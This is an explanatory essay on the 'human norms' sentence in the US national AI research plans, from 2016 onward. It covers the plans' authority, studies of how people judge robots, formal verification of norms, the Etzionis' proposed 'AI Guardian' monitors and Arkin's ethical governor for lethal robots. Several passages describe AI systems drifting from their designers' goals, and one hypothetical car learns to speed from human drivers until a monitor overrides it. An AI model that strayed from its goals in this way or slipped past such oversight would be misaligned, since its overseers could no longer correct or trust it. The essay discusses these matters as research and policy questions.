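# Human norms as a standard for machines in US federal AI research plans since 2016

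## What the federal AI research plans are and what they can require

The *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* lists the kinds of artificial intelligence (AI) research the US government thinks federal money should support. The National Science and Technology Council, a coordinating body in the White House, published the first version in October 2016. It issued a revision under the same main title in June 2019 and another, the *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update*, in May 2023.

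In every version, Strategy 3 is titled "Understand and Address the Ethical, Legal, and Societal Implications of AI". In 2016 it opened by stating that people expect AI agents acting on their own to follow the formal and informal norms that people apply to one another (the "norms sentence"). That is a lot to expect of a machine, and the council put it in a research plan, which is a fairly weak kind of government document. How much authority the sentence could have depends partly on who wrote it and what powers they had.

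### The bodies that write the plans

Congress created the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) in 1976 to advise the president on scientific and technical questions. Each year, OSTP also helps the Office of Management and Budget, which assembles the president's budget request, review federal research spending. OSTP's director manages the National Science and Technology Council, which works through committees and working groups of officials from the agencies that do or fund science.

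The council's Networking and Information Technology Research and Development (NITRD) subcommittee steers a computing research program that many agencies run jointly. The program dates back to the High-Performance Computing Act of 1991.

A task force prepared the 2016 plan in about four months. In May of that year OSTP announced a new council Subcommittee on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence. Slides on the site of the HPC User Forum, a group for users of high-performance computers, list seven functions for the subcommittee, including publishing a plan for unclassified AI research. On June 15 the subcommittee gave that job to NITRD, which formed the task force. Lynne Parker of the National Science Foundation and Jason Matheny of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity co-chaired it. Its members came from agencies such as the National Institutes of Health, NASA, the National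 Security Agency and the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA. None represented an agency that mainly regulates an industry. The task force drew on public meetings, agency spending data and replies to a request for information (RFI), a federal notice that invites written comments from anyone.

In 2018 the White House added a more senior body, the Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, made up of the heads of the departments and agencies that do most of the government's AI research. The council said in 2019 that the Select Committee advises on priorities, the machine learning subcommittee maintains the plan, and a NITRD working group of program managers and technical experts coordinates the research and reports what the government spends on it.

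### Seven strategies, then eight, then nine

The 2016 plan has seven strategies, which cover long-term research, collaboration between people and AI, ethical and legal implications, safety and security, shared datasets, standards and benchmarks, and the research workforce. Strategy 3, on ethical and legal implications, fills about a page and a half. In a diagram of the plan, the council placed it among the foundations that should support all other AI research and applications. The council noted in the caption that the order of the strategies implies no ranking.

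The Select Committee began the 2019 update with a request for information in September 2018. Nearly 50 researchers, companies, societies and individuals replied. According to the council, nobody asked it to remove a strategy, but many asked for closer work with industry, so it added an eighth strategy on partnerships between government and the private sector. It kept the 2016 text of the first seven strategies with minor edits and put new material above it in shaded boxes. Strategy 3 in the 2019 version therefore contains text from both 2016 and 2019.

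OSTP issued the next RFI in February 2022 and received over 60 responses. The council reported that most of them touched on either Strategy 3 or Strategy 4, which covers safety and security. The 2023 update adds a ninth strategy, on international collaboration in research. Strategy 3 again kept its number and heading, but the council rewrote much of the text under it.

### What a plan can do

These plans guide government-funded research, whether in federal laboratories or at universities. The government spent an estimated $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research in 2015, according to the 2016 plan. The council wanted federal money to go to research that companies were unlikely to fund, reasoning that private firms underinvest in research whose benefits everybody shares.

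The plan influences research only loosely. When the council names a gap in knowledge, an agency decides whether the gap falls within its mission and, if so, asks for money in its budget request. If Congress grants the money, the agency writes a call for proposals, and researchers apply if the subject interests them. The plan bears on the agency's decision about its mission and perhaps on the wording of the call, but it allocates no money, and people later in the process can drop the idea without breaking any rule.

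The 2016 plan states that it does not set policy on the research or use of AI, or define research agendas for individual agencies, which "may pursue priorities consistent with their missions, capabilities, authorities, and budgets". Michael Kratsios, then the president's deputy assistant for technology policy, wrote in his letter introducing the 2019 update that the plan "does not define specific research agendas for Federal agency investments", although it does give "an expectation for the overall portfolio". According to its introduction, that update covers only research and development and recommends no policy or regulatory action on how anyone governs or deploys AI. The 2023 update also leaves regulation to other documents. It names two, neither of which binds companies either: the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a White House statement of principles, and the AI Risk Management Framework,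 a guide from the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

President Trump used an executive order, rather than a research plan, to direct the heads of agencies that fund research to treat AI as a priority in their spending proposals. But the passage that the council quoted from Executive Order 13859, of February 2019, let each agency do so "as appropriate" to its mission.

So a company whose delivery robot parks across a wheelchair ramp has not violated any of the three plans, though it may well have violated a law that applies independently of them.

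In the 2016 plan, the council described one way that research could lead to binding requirements, which was through government purchasing. Under Strategy 6, on standards, it suggested that agencies write requirements for AI standards into their requests for proposals. If researchers had turned a human norm into a technical standard, a federal agency could have required its suppliers to meet it. The requirement would have applied only to firms that sell to the government.

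In Recommendation 1 of the 2016 plan, the council called on agencies to develop, through NITRD, a framework for implementing Strategies 1 to 6, which include the one on ethics. The framework was to take account of each agency's mission, authority and budget. The council added that agencies might need new funding programs, and it suggested that NITRD consider forming a working group on AI, which it then lacked. It also asked for "detailed roadmaps" to close the gaps in capability.

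Three years later the council reported that it had set up a framework to implement this recommendation. The framework it described consists of the three tiers of officials: the Select Committee, the machine learning subcommittee and the NITRD working group. It establishes who meets and who reports to whom, but not which agency should deliver what under Strategy 3, or by when.

### What Congress added in 2020

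The administration of the day chose to write both the 2016 plan and the 2019 update. Congress made such a plan a legal requirement with the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which took effect on January 1, 2021 and is a chapter of the United States Code, *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2020). The Act directs OSTP, acting through the council, to establish or designate an interagency committee. That committee had to develop a strategic plan for AI within two years and must update it at least every three years. The White House gave this role to the Select Committee, and made that committee permanent, when it announced the office that supports the initiative.

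The Act requires the plan to establish "goals, priorities, and metrics" for seven kinds of activity, among them funding long-term research across disciplines, supplying datasets and computing facilities, and training a workforce. The third item in the Act's list is support for research and other activities on ethical, legal, safety, bias and similar societal issues, which gives the subject of Strategy 3 a statutory basis. But the provision calls only for work on these issues. It sets no standard for how an AI system should behave and does not mention norms.

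The committee's powers over money are also limited. Each year it must propose a coordinated budget to the Office of Management and Budget and report to Congress on spending, but it cannot set the budget. An advisory committee, with members from universities, companies, civil society groups and federal laboratories, reviews progress against the metrics and advises on whether the initiative adequately addresses ethical and legal issues. The provision requiring the plan sets no penalty if the plan is late or missing. The initiative expires ten years after the Act took effect.

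The 2023 update was the first under the Act and appeared about four months after the two-year deadline. In its closing pages, the council proposed the metrics that Congress had asked for. They cover the level of investment in AI research and education, the number of fellowships and similar awards, and the number of programs that several agencies run together. They also count the users and datasets of a planned national research resource for AI, and the federally supported testbeds in a NITRD inventory. The council called this an initial set and left room to revise it. None of these metrics measures whether AI systems follow human norms.

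Counted from May 2023, the next update was due in May 2026, but work on a replacement started well before that. In April 2025 NITRD's coordination office, acting for OSTP, published *Request for Information on the Development of a 2025 National Artificial Intelligence* (2025) in the Federal Register, asking the public how to rewrite "the previous administration's" version. According to NITRD's *Comments received in Response To Request for Information*, comments closed on May 29, 2025, and the new plan would map out federal research for the next three to five years. The Trump administration's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) also called for the new plan's publication. It is unclear whether it has been published. Stan (2026), in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*, described OSTP in August 2026 as an office that "still owes an AI plan", which may mean this plan or another.

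### Norms, agents and operational requirements

A *norm* is a shared standard of what people ought to do, may do or must not do in a given situation, and people uphold it with sanctions or disapproval. In a cinema, for instance, people ought to silence their phones, may eat popcorn and must not film the screen.

A *formal norm* is one that an institution has written down and enforces, such as a statute, a regulation or a professional code. For example, a police officer can fine a driver who ignores the speed limit outside a school. An *informal norm* is unwritten, and people enforce it only through approval and disapproval. Nobody can fine a customer who pushes past the queue in a bakery, but the other customers will probably show their disapproval.

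The norms sentence concerns *autonomous agents*, which are AI systems that choose and carry out actions without a person approving each one. A robot vacuum cleaner that picks its own route around the furniture is an example. The term excludes a navigation app that suggests a route to a human driver, though such an app could still count as AI under the 2020 Act, whose definition includes systems that only make predictions or recommendations.

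A requirement is *operational* when it is worded precisely enough for a builder to design to it and a tester to tell whether a system meets it. "Keep the refrigerator at 40 degrees Fahrenheit or below" is operational, since anyone with a thermometer can check. "Keep the food fresh" is closer to what the owner wants, but a builder would have to ask which food, how fresh and for how long.

In the 2016 plan's strategy on safety, the council used engineers' distinction between verification, which establishes that a system meets its formal specifications, and validation, which establishes that it meets the user's needs. A refrigerator specified to hold 38 degrees passes verification if it does so, but it fails validation if the milk still goes sour in two days. Verification requires a specification, so before anyone could verify that a robot queues properly, someone would have to write down what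 proper queuing is.

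## The 2016 sentence on human norms and what it asks

The sentence on human norms appears twice in the 2016 plan, and the two versions cover different machines. In the executive summary, the National Science and Technology Council wrote that "we expect AI technologies" to follow "the formal and informal norms to which we hold our fellow humans". In the body of the plan, at the head of Strategy 3, the sentence begins "When AI agents act autonomously, we expect them to behave" and ends with the same words about norms.

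### AI technologies or autonomous agents

The term "AI technologies" covers everything the plan is about, including spam filters and programs that read handwriting. The version in the body covers only agents, and only while they act autonomously. If a car drives itself on the highway but hands control back to the driver in town, that version applies to it only on the highway.

Suppose a bank uses a program to score loan applications, and a loan officer makes each decision. Under the narrower version, the usual norms against discrimination apply to the officer and the bank but not to the program. Under the broader version, people expect the program itself to follow those norms, even though it only produces a score.

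The number of systems the narrower version covers depends on how much people leave to machines. In Strategy 2, on collaboration between people and AI, the council sorted AI systems' work into three roles. A system may do side tasks for a human decision maker, such as retrieving information. It may help when a person has too much to attend to, as a ground proximity warning does in a cockpit. Or it may act instead of a person, as when a nuclear reactor control room needs a very fast response. The narrower version covers systems that act instead of people but not those that only retrieve information. Warning systems are harder to place, because a warning is an action of sorts but the pilot still flies the plane.

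The council thought most AI systems would collaborate with people rather than replace them. It gave underwater and deep space exploration as examples of where completely autonomous systems would matter, and in those places there are very few people whose norms a machine could break.

The narrower version also does not fit well with the research listed beneath it. The first topic in Strategy 3 is the worry that data-intensive algorithms, through error or misuse, harm people of a particular gender, age, race or economic class. Many such algorithms only give advice, so a strict reading of the condition about autonomy would exclude them.

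The council did not explain why the versions differ. Perhaps the condition was lost when someone shortened the sentence for the summary. But the summary probably reaches more readers than page 26. NITRD, for instance, reproduces it in the plan's entry in the federal data catalogue, so anyone who reads only that entry sees just the broader version.

### Who wrote it, and who "we" are

The sentence has no known author. The plan lists the thirteen task force members and another seventeen people who helped write, edit and review it, but does not identify who wrote each section. Bryan Biegel and James Kurose, co-chairs of the NITRD subcommittee, credited the task force as a whole in the letter of October 13, 2016 that the National Science and Technology Council published with the plan. The sentence also has no footnote, although the council cited an open letter on AI research priorities a few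 lines later.

"We" could therefore mean the officials who wrote the plan. But "our fellow humans" suggests a much larger group, since federal officials expect decent behavior from other people as well as from each other. The council most likely meant people in general, or at least the American public, whose norms vary.

*Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a companion report on AI policy from the National Science and Technology Council, says that OSTP's June 2016 request for information from the public drew 161 responses. Respondents wrote what they chose to about AI. The request was not a survey of how people expect machines to behave, and the council cited no such survey for the norms sentence.

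### Whether "expect" predicts or demands

A teacher who expects rain tomorrow is making a forecast, but when she expects her pupils to hand in their essays tomorrow, she is making a demand, and she can do so even if she doubts that more than half of them will.

Government writers used the word in both ways. In the letter introducing the companion report, John Holdren and Megan Smith, two senior White House officials, used it for a forecast when they wrote that, in the council's view, "it is to be expected" that machines will match or exceed people at more and more tasks. In the plan itself, though, the council used a different verb for its forecasts, writing that it "assumes" AI will grow more sophisticated and industry will invest more in it.

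The sentence on human norms is better read as a demand than as a prediction. The council went on to call for research into designing AI that aligns with ethical, legal and social principles, and there would be little need for that research if machines were going to follow human norms anyway. It also wrote that AI systems are judged by law and ethics, and people judge behavior against a standard rather than a prediction.

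The computer scientist Munindar Singh uses "expectation" in this sense when he defines norms for his students. In *Social Computing and Decentralized AI*, Singh (2025) calls a norm a "legitimate expectation", which is stronger than a convention, and says it must be possible to violate it. An honesty box at a farm stand relies on a norm because people can take the goods without paying. By this definition, a robot that physically cannot enter the kitchen is not following the house rule about staying out of it.

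Even if the sentence is read as a demand, it also claims that people do make this demand of machines. The council relied on that claim, since it used "therefore" to introduce its next sentence, about law and ethics. If people expect something else of machines, the premise of the council's reasoning is false.

### The same rules, performance or accountability

"Norms to which we hold our fellow humans" could mean that machines should follow the same rules as people, perform as well as people, or answer for their failures as people do.

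The most natural reading is that machines should follow the same rules as people, because the sentence is about how machines behave. On this reading, a delivery robot should wait at a red light because pedestrians should. Support for this reading comes later in Strategy 3, where the council asked researchers to work toward systems that conform to "existing laws, social norms and ethics".

People developed their norms for people, so those norms do not always fit machines. The rule against drunk driving is irrelevant to a self-driving car. No one has ever needed a norm to stop shop assistants from memorizing the face of everybody who walks past the window, because no shop assistant could do it. A camera could, and the norms for shop assistants would not help anyone decide whether it should.

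*Shaping New Norms for AI* (Baronchelli, 2023) argues that AI urgently needs new norms, which is different from applying existing ones. Formal authorities or informal institutions might set them, or they might emerge spontaneously among ordinary people. This is difficult, according to Baronchelli, because AI changes much faster than norms usually form. Until new norms form, a machine that faithfully followed existing ones would have no guidance in cases like the camera.

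The same level of performance would be a lower bar than it sounds. People expect a driver to take reasonable care but forgive some mistakes, and a driverless car that only had to match people could make those mistakes too. The government evidently hoped for more, since the council predicted in the companion report that automated vehicles would probably save many lives by reducing driver error. It would be strange to excuse a car for a crash it could have avoided just because an ordinary driver could not have avoided it.

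Accountability is the hardest of these to transfer to machines. When people hold someone to a norm, they penalize that person for breaking it, perhaps with a fine or by ending dinner invitations. A customer who pushes past the queue in a bakery may blush when the others glare. An engineer could build a robot to detect glares and go to the back of the line, but the glare would then be a signal, like a red light, and the robot would suffer nothing. Its owner or manufacturer could answer for it instead. The council did not say which of them should, or whether punishing somebody else would still count as holding the machine to the norm.

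### How law and ethics "inform and adjudge"

In the next sentence, the council called law and ethics "fundamental social ordering forces" and concluded that they "both inform and adjudge the behavior of AI systems". The same standards would thus guide a system's behavior beforehand and be used to judge it afterwards. For example, an engineer would design a hospital robot to the standards that a court would later apply to a patient's complaint about it.

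The engineer therefore has to predict how a court will later rule. This is a familiar problem in law, and companies pay lawyers to help with it. Ethics has no court, so if the patient, the nurse and the patient's daughter judge the robot differently, no authority can settle whose judgment the engineer should have followed.

Law and ethics are also not quite the same as formal and informal norms. A hospital's written dress code is a formal norm but not a law. Standing too close to a stranger in an elevator breaks an informal norm, but few people would call it unethical. A robot that stood too close would not meet the standard in the sentence on norms, but it might meet the standard in the sentence on law and ethics, which supposedly follows from it.

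The council wrote "inform and adjudge" in the present tense, as though describing something that already happens. In the next paragraph the council was less sure, and called it a challenge to work out how legal and ethical principles apply to AI, especially principles about autonomy, agency and control.

The companion report gives ethics and law a more modest role. The council recommended ethical training for people who build AI, so that they understand their responsibilities, and said they also need technical tools to put good intentions into practice. In that account, ethics guides engineers and affects machines only through what the engineers build. The council also advised policymakers to first ask whether existing regulations already deal with a risk or need adapting. This makes existing rules a starting point for policy, which is a weaker claim than saying that machines should follow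 them.

### Two other human standards in the plan

In Strategy 2 of the plan, as in Strategy 3, machines have to meet a human standard. The council wrote that future systems "must be able to account for human social norms and act accordingly". The sentence appears in a passage about making AI easier to work with, where the council also asked for systems that interrupt people only when appropriate and recognize their users' emotions. A hospital AI assistant that waits for a nurse to finish speaking before it reads out a lab result would do well by this standard.

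Strategy 2 aims for smooth collaboration, and the passage does not mention law. A machine could be excellent at collaborating smoothly and still behave terribly. For example, a chatbot that defrauds pensioners takes careful account of the norms of polite conversation, such as when to call and how long to chat before mentioning money, while breaking the norms against lying and stealing.

Strategy 4, on safety, uses yet another standard, which is what the programmer intended. The council listed "goal misspecification" as a challenge, meaning that the goals programmed into a system differ from the ones the programmer intended. It also called for research on *value alignment*, which means making a system's goals match what people intend or value. One line of that research was "value learning", in which a system infers its users' values, goals or intentions. Another was software that checks whether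 a system still behaves consistently with its designers' original goals.

A machine can match somebody's intentions and still break norms, or the reverse. If a debt collector wants an agent that telephones people at three in the morning, and the agent does so, it carries out his intentions but breaks an informal norm and very probably the law. If a shopping robot misreads its instructions and buys twelve pounds of onions instead of twelve onions, but queues politely and pays the full price, it follows every norm in the shop without doing what its owner intended.

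The two standards also concern different people. The programmers, designers and users in Strategy 4 all have a say in what the machine is for. The norms sentence also covers how the machine treats people who have no say, such as the person the debt collector wakes. Research on value alignment could help with this if the values a system learned included respect for other people's norms, but a system that learned only what the debt collector wanted would keep calling.

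### A driverless car where traffic moves at 72

A driverless car might be on a highway where the speed limit is 65 miles per hour and traffic is moving at 72. The speed limit is a formal norm. Keeping up with traffic is an informal one, which other drivers enforce by tailgating and flashing their headlights. Both versions of the norms sentence apply to the car because it acts autonomously. Both refer to "formal *and* informal norms", but the car cannot obey the speed limit and keep up with traffic at the same time.

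If the car keeps to 65 mph, a vehicle 300 feet behind will catch up in about half a minute and have to brake or change lanes, and so will the vehicle after that. On a wide road, the car can avoid some of this by staying on the right, where people tolerate slower vehicles. That does not help when there is only one lane or when the car has to overtake a truck doing 60.

There is a good case for putting the law first. A company that programs its cars to drive at 72 has decided in advance, and in writing, to break the law in every car it sells, while a person who drifts up to 72 with everybody else has made a small decision about one car. The council also wanted policymakers to start with existing regulation.

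The standard in the plan is the norms "to which we hold" other people, and people do not hold each other strictly to a 65 mph speed limit. In many places the police will let a driver pass at 72, and the drivers behind would prefer that speed. If the norm is what people enforce, it is closer to 72 than to 65. After a crash, however, an injured passenger's lawyer is likely to ask about the posted limit. The car would then have followed one norm and a court would judge it by another, although the council expected law and ethics to serve both purposes.

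According to *Norm Deviation in Multiagent Systems* (2023), a responsible autonomous agent must respect the norms that apply to it, but also depart from them when following them blindly may lead to worse outcomes. Human drivers do this when they cross a solid line to get around a fallen tree. To apply this to the car driving at 65, an engineer would have to know which outcomes count. Driving at 72 may mean fewer sudden lane changes around the car, but any crash will be worse.

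The council knew that values would conflict, and in Strategy 3 it asked for methods to resolve such conflicts where strict rules are impracticable. But it did not say whether formal or informal norms take priority, so the norms sentence cannot be used as a test in this case. An engineer could defend either speed as what people expect, and a tester would have no grounds for failing either.

### Whether people hold machines to human norms

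The council assumed that people hold machines to human norms. Psychologists had already begun to test a similar idea. In 2015 Bertram Malle and colleagues published what they described as the first comparison of people's moral judgments about humans and robots. *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022) describes how they used a version of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill four people unless someone pulls a lever to divert it, killing one person instead.

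Malle and colleagues ran two online experiments with a total of 316 participants. Participants judged whether a human or robot agent's choices were permissible, whether those choices were wrong and how much blame the agent deserved. They expected the robot, more strongly than the human, to sacrifice one person for the good of the others, and blamed the robot more than the human for not doing so. They generally thought the sacrifice was permissible for a human.

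In *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, Malle and Scheutz found the same pattern in three further studies. In the same dilemma, people blamed robots more for failing to act than for acting, and did the reverse for humans. This is awkward for the norms sentence, because an engineer who tried to avoid blame by copying the pattern people apply to humans would build a robot that stands by the lever and does nothing, which is what people blame robots more for.

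Other researchers have looked for a general rule behind such differences. *Why people judge humans differently from machines* describes more than 80 randomized experiments comparing reactions to humans and machines. The researchers concluded that people judge machines mainly by outcomes and humans more by their intentions. This rule would also apply outside trolley problems. If a nurse gives a patient the wrong pill because someone mislabeled the bottle, people give her some credit for her good intentions. On this account, they would give a dispensing machine in the same position less credit for any good intentions it had.

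Outcomes cannot be the whole explanation, though. *Innocence over utilitarianism* describes eight experiments, with 3,752 participants, on a rescue dilemma in which doing nothing was not an option. People thought better of a robot that rescued one innocent accident victim than of a robot that rescued two people who had caused the accident. The pattern recurred in a web survey of about 19,000 people. People apparently cared about who deserved rescue as well as how many were saved, as they might with a human rescuer, though the researchers describe the moral standards for robots as heightened.

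Some recent evidence supports the council. In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025) found in two studies that people blamed agents who broke a norm more than agents who kept to it, and that the difference was the same for humans and machines. In a third study, the more people blamed one agent, the less they blamed the other, whichever of them was the machine. They concluded that when people see machines as autonomous actors, they hold them "to the same moral standards as humans". This is very close to the version of the norms sentence in the body of the plan, which includes a similar condition.

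These findings can be reconciled. The studies by Meier and colleagues measured how much people blamed agents that broke a norm and agents that kept to it. In the trolley experiments, people also differed over what the agent ought to do. People may blame a machine and a person alike once they agree that each has broken a norm, but they may not always apply the same norm to both. If so, the council was right about blame but wrong about norms in at least some dilemmas. This explanation is somewhat tentative, because failing to find a difference between humans and machines is weaker evidence than finding one.

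*Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* reviews studies in which people blamed machines less than, as much as or more than humans, and concludes that the evidence is mixed and seems to depend strongly on context. In a set of examples that the researchers Shank and DeSanti based on real cases of AI breaking moral norms, people judged the AI significantly less harshly than a human.

The context includes how the robot looks and how people describe it. *Robots in the moral loop*, a study of AI advisers in military decisions, cites earlier work showing that the gap between blame for humans and blame for robots shrinks when designers make the robot more humanlike. In the seven experiments of *The impact of action descriptions on attribution of moral responsibility towards robots*, participants read short stories about what a robot or a human did. When the stories described the robot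 as if it had a mind, people held it more responsible for bad consequences than for good ones. After the researchers removed those descriptions and clarified their question about responsibility, the pattern reversed, and people gave both robots and humans more praise for good consequences. If the wording of a story can affect how people judge a robot, a manufacturer's advertising might also affect which norms they apply to it.

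People may also object to a machine making the decision at all. In *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*, Bigman and Gray ran nine studies and found that participants disliked having machines make moral decisions in driving, law, medicine and the military, partly because they thought that machines lack a complete mind. In *Permissibility, Moral Emotions, and Perceived Moral Agency in Autonomous Driving Dilemmas*, Dong, You and Li (2025) gave 254 people a dilemma in which a pedestrian might be sacrificed and 269 people one in which the driver might be. In both experiments, participants preferred to leave the decision to a human driver. For these participants, a machine that followed every human norm would still break a norm that applies only to machines, which is that they should not make such decisions.

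Most of this research is also about emergencies, while the norms sentence covers everyday behavior too, such as queuing in a bakery. *Robots in the moral loop* notes that most of the evidence comes from one-off laboratory encounters, often with a single dilemma. It also cites some work on more ordinary behavior, in which robots that cheated or were rude made people uncomfortable and less willing to rely on them. These findings fit the council's claim quite well and suggest that people apply some everyday norms to robots, but they do not show that people are as strict with a rude robot as with a rude person.

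Researchers also have to infer a good deal from blame. In *A systematic review of moral agency in artificial agents*, Tok, Powell and Guellaï (2026) examined 36 studies of when people see machines as moral agents. They found that a direct measure had only recently become available and that few of the studies had used it, so they also relied on indirect signs such as blame. But people blame things for many reasons, and someone who curses a printer is not necessarily holding it to a norm.

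### Which human the machine stands in for

The phrase "our fellow humans" raises a further difficulty, because people rarely hold each other to norms simply as humans. They hold a nurse to different norms than a neighbor. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2025) builds an account of AI on this observation. It argues that relationships serve different cooperative functions, namely care, transaction, hierarchy and mating, and that each type of relationship has its own norms about these functions. The norms can also differ for each person within a relationship. A boss may give orders to an employee, but not the other way around.

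The main example is a chatbot. A user tells it that he is lonely and depressed and has no one to talk to, and it replies that it cannot discuss his personal life and suggests that he look for help elsewhere. This reply is badly wrong if the chatbot's job is to screen people for mental health problems. If it is a math tutor, the reply may be sensible, and the user might even feel embarrassed at having told it so much. An engineer who knew only that the chatbot should follow the norms for fellow humans could not tell whether it should reply this way.

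Specifying the role helps, but it may not be enough. Earp and colleagues point out that AI systems differ from people in ways that bear on these norms. For example, AI systems do not get tired and probably have no conscious experience. It is inconsiderate to call a human tutor at four in the morning, mostly because the tutor is asleep, but that reason does not apply to an AI tutor. The company that provides an AI system also influences what it does. A human friend who tells you to stay and talk for another hour presumably wants your company, whereas an AI friend may do so because its provider earns more when you stay. Earp and colleagues therefore treat it as an open question whether human norms will, or should, carry over to AI in each kind of relationship.

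The driverless car has the same problem. People expect a hired driver to listen when a passenger says she is late for a flight, but they expect a bus driver to keep to the route regardless. Before an engineer could apply the norms for human drivers to the car, someone would have to decide which kind of driver it is replacing.

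## The methods the 2016 plan proposed for making machines follow norms

The National Science and Technology Council left researchers to work out how to build machines that follow human norms. Under the heading "Building ethical AI" in Strategy 3, it asked them to develop architectures and algorithms that would be "verifiably consistent with, or conform to, existing laws, social norms and ethics", and admitted that this was "clearly a very challenging task". An architecture is the way designers divide a system into parts, such as one that plans a route and another that steers.

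The council cited four papers on how to design such architectures: an opinion article, a paper about armed military robots, a paper opposing the attempt to give machines ethics, and a workshop paper on humanlike morality for robots. The council also proposed training AI systems on difficult cases that people have already judged, and giving the systems principles for resolving conflicts between values.

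### What verification needs

To verify that a machine follows a norm, engineers need a written version of the norm, a model of the machine and a way to check that the model satisfies the written norm.

Some researchers write norms in temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues (2019), in *Engaging in Dialogue about an Agent's Norms and Behaviors*, used it for an imaginary robot on a shopping trip. The robot's rule against stealing is roughly that, for every object, it must always avoid leaving the store with the object unless it has bought it. The speed limit is simpler. If v is a car's speed and L is the posted limit, the norm is

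G (v ≤ L)

where G means "at every moment".

The model lists the car's possible states, described by details such as its speed and lane, and how it can move between them. A program then searches for a reachable state in which the car breaks the norm. If it finds one, such as the car doing 68 at the bottom of a hill, the engineers have a fault to fix. If it searches every state and finds none, the engineers have verified that the model follows the written norm. Logicians write this as M ⊨ φ, where M is the model and φ is the norm.

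The number of states grows quickly as vehicles are added. If the model records only a vehicle's speed, in whole miles per hour from 0 to 80, and which of three lanes it is in, one vehicle has 243 possible states, two have 59,049, and three have more than 14 million. The council acknowledged in Strategy 4 that many AI systems work in environments with too many states to examine exhaustively. It also warned that systems that keep learning after deployment may be hard to predict. If a car learns from each day's driving, a proof that held for it earlier may no longer hold.

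Informal norms are also hard to write down. Most drivers think it is rude to follow too closely, but they tolerate smaller gaps in heavy traffic than on an empty road. If an engineer wrote the rule "never follow within 100 feet", a program could confirm that the car obeys it, but not that 100 feet is what people mean by "too closely". The system that Kasenberg and colleagues built could not have taken this rule from a user. It accepted spoken-style commands only about properties of single objects, such as whether the robot had bought the watch, and a following distance involves two vehicles.

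The driverless car from the previous section shows another problem. It is on a highway where the limit is 65 miles per hour and traffic is moving at 72. An engineer might write the formal norm as v ≤ 65 and the informal one as "stay within 3 miles per hour of the traffic", which means a speed between 69 and 75. No speed satisfies both, so a verification program would correctly report that every possible car fails. The engineer would have to drop or weaken one of the norms before any car could pass, and the council had not said which one.

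### A monitor that rides along

In *Designing AI Systems that Obey Our Laws and Values*, Etzioni and Etzioni (2016) proposed using AI systems, which they called "AI Guardians", to oversee other AI systems. They argued that people could not do this alone because AI systems keep learning after launch and may stray from their programmers' guidelines faster than anyone could follow. Many are also opaque, sometimes even to their programmers.

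The Etzionis imagined several kinds of guardian. An interrogator, for example, would find out why a company's drones keep crashing, and an auditor would examine the software that helps a hospital choose treatments for intensive care patients. The council took up another kind, the monitor, which it described as a separate agent that assesses whether each action of the operational system is ethical or legal.

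The monitor example in the Etzionis' article is very close to the case of the car at 65. A driverless car observes that human drivers break the speed limit and learns to do the same, and a monitor in the car is meant to prevent this. The Etzionis would evidently keep the car at 65. They treated the other drivers' speed as a bad example, whereas the norms sentence gives it some authority by referring to informal norms.

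A monitor for speeding would be easy to build, since it only has to compare the car's speed with the limit. The Etzionis likened guardians to a circuit breaker, which is much less sophisticated than the electrical system it protects but quite reliable. The comparison works well for speeding, because a circuit breaker also responds when one quantity passes a threshold. But a monitor that could recognize inconsiderate driving would need a lot of information about how people drive, and it might be nearly as complicated as the system it monitored.

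The Etzionis also wanted lenient monitors. Their guardians would stop systems from straying "unduly" but leave them a great deal of latitude. Someone would still have to decide whether driving 67 in a 65 mph zone is undue, or 72 for the few seconds it takes to pass a truck, and what the monitor should do about it. The Etzionis mentioned complaints that automatic emergency brakes gave false alarms and made sudden stops that endangered other cars. A monitor that braked hard whenever the car reached 66 could do more harm than the speeding.

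For moral questions that the law leaves open, the Etzionis proposed an "ethics bot" that would infer an owner's moral preferences from records of the owner's behavior, including those on the owner's computers. Advertisers already used similar methods to infer what people want to buy. For a driverless car, the moral questions include whether to save fuel, whether to stay in the slower lanes when children are on board and whether to wake a sleeping passenger after detecting an accident. The Etzionis thought it impractical to ask every owner to enter such preferences and "equally problematic" to draw on what the community considers ethical.

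But a norm is a shared standard, and an ethics bot would follow one person's standards. The Etzionis divided a community's values into those it enforces by law, such as the ban on theft, and those it leaves to each person, such as whether to give to charity. Informal norms fit into neither group. Pushing past a queue is legal, but the people waiting do not regard it as a private choice, as they might regard not giving to charity. If a driver never lets anyone merge, his ethics bot would presumably make his car behave the same way.

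The article reports no experiment and describes no working guardian. The Etzionis mainly wanted to put guardians on the research agenda, and they succeeded, at least on paper. They left ultimate authority with the people who build and use AI systems, and wanted every system, including guardians, to have an off switch. The car's manufacturer and owner would therefore have to decide how the monitor treats speeding, and either might prefer that the car drive at 72.

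### Logical constraints from military robots

The council also cited *Governing Lethal Behavior*, a 2007 technical report by Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology. The council's footnote gives the title as "Governing Legal Behavior", so someone who read only the plan might not realize that the report is about robots that kill people in war.

Arkin wanted such robots to obey the laws of war and the rules of engagement, which are orders about when soldiers may use force. He described the problem with sets. P is the set of all the responses a robot can make, and P_lethal is the part of P that involves lethal force. P_lethal is then divided into P_l-ethical, the lethal responses that the robot's constraints permit, and P_l-unethical, those that they do not. If ρ is the response the robot actually makes, the requirement is

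ρ ∉ P_l-unethical

or, in words, that the robot never carries out an unethical lethal response. A set of constraints, C, determines which lethal responses are ethical.

Briggs (2010), in *Governing Lethal Behavior*, slides for a university course, listed the architecture's parts as an ethical governor, ethical behavior control, an ethical adapter and a responsibility advisor. The governor is the part closest to the Etzionis' monitor. It sits between the software that chooses a response and the hardware that carries it out, and blocks any lethal response that violates a constraint. Before a mission, the responsibility advisor tells the robot's operators what they will be responsible for, and they must explicitly accept this before they can use the robot.

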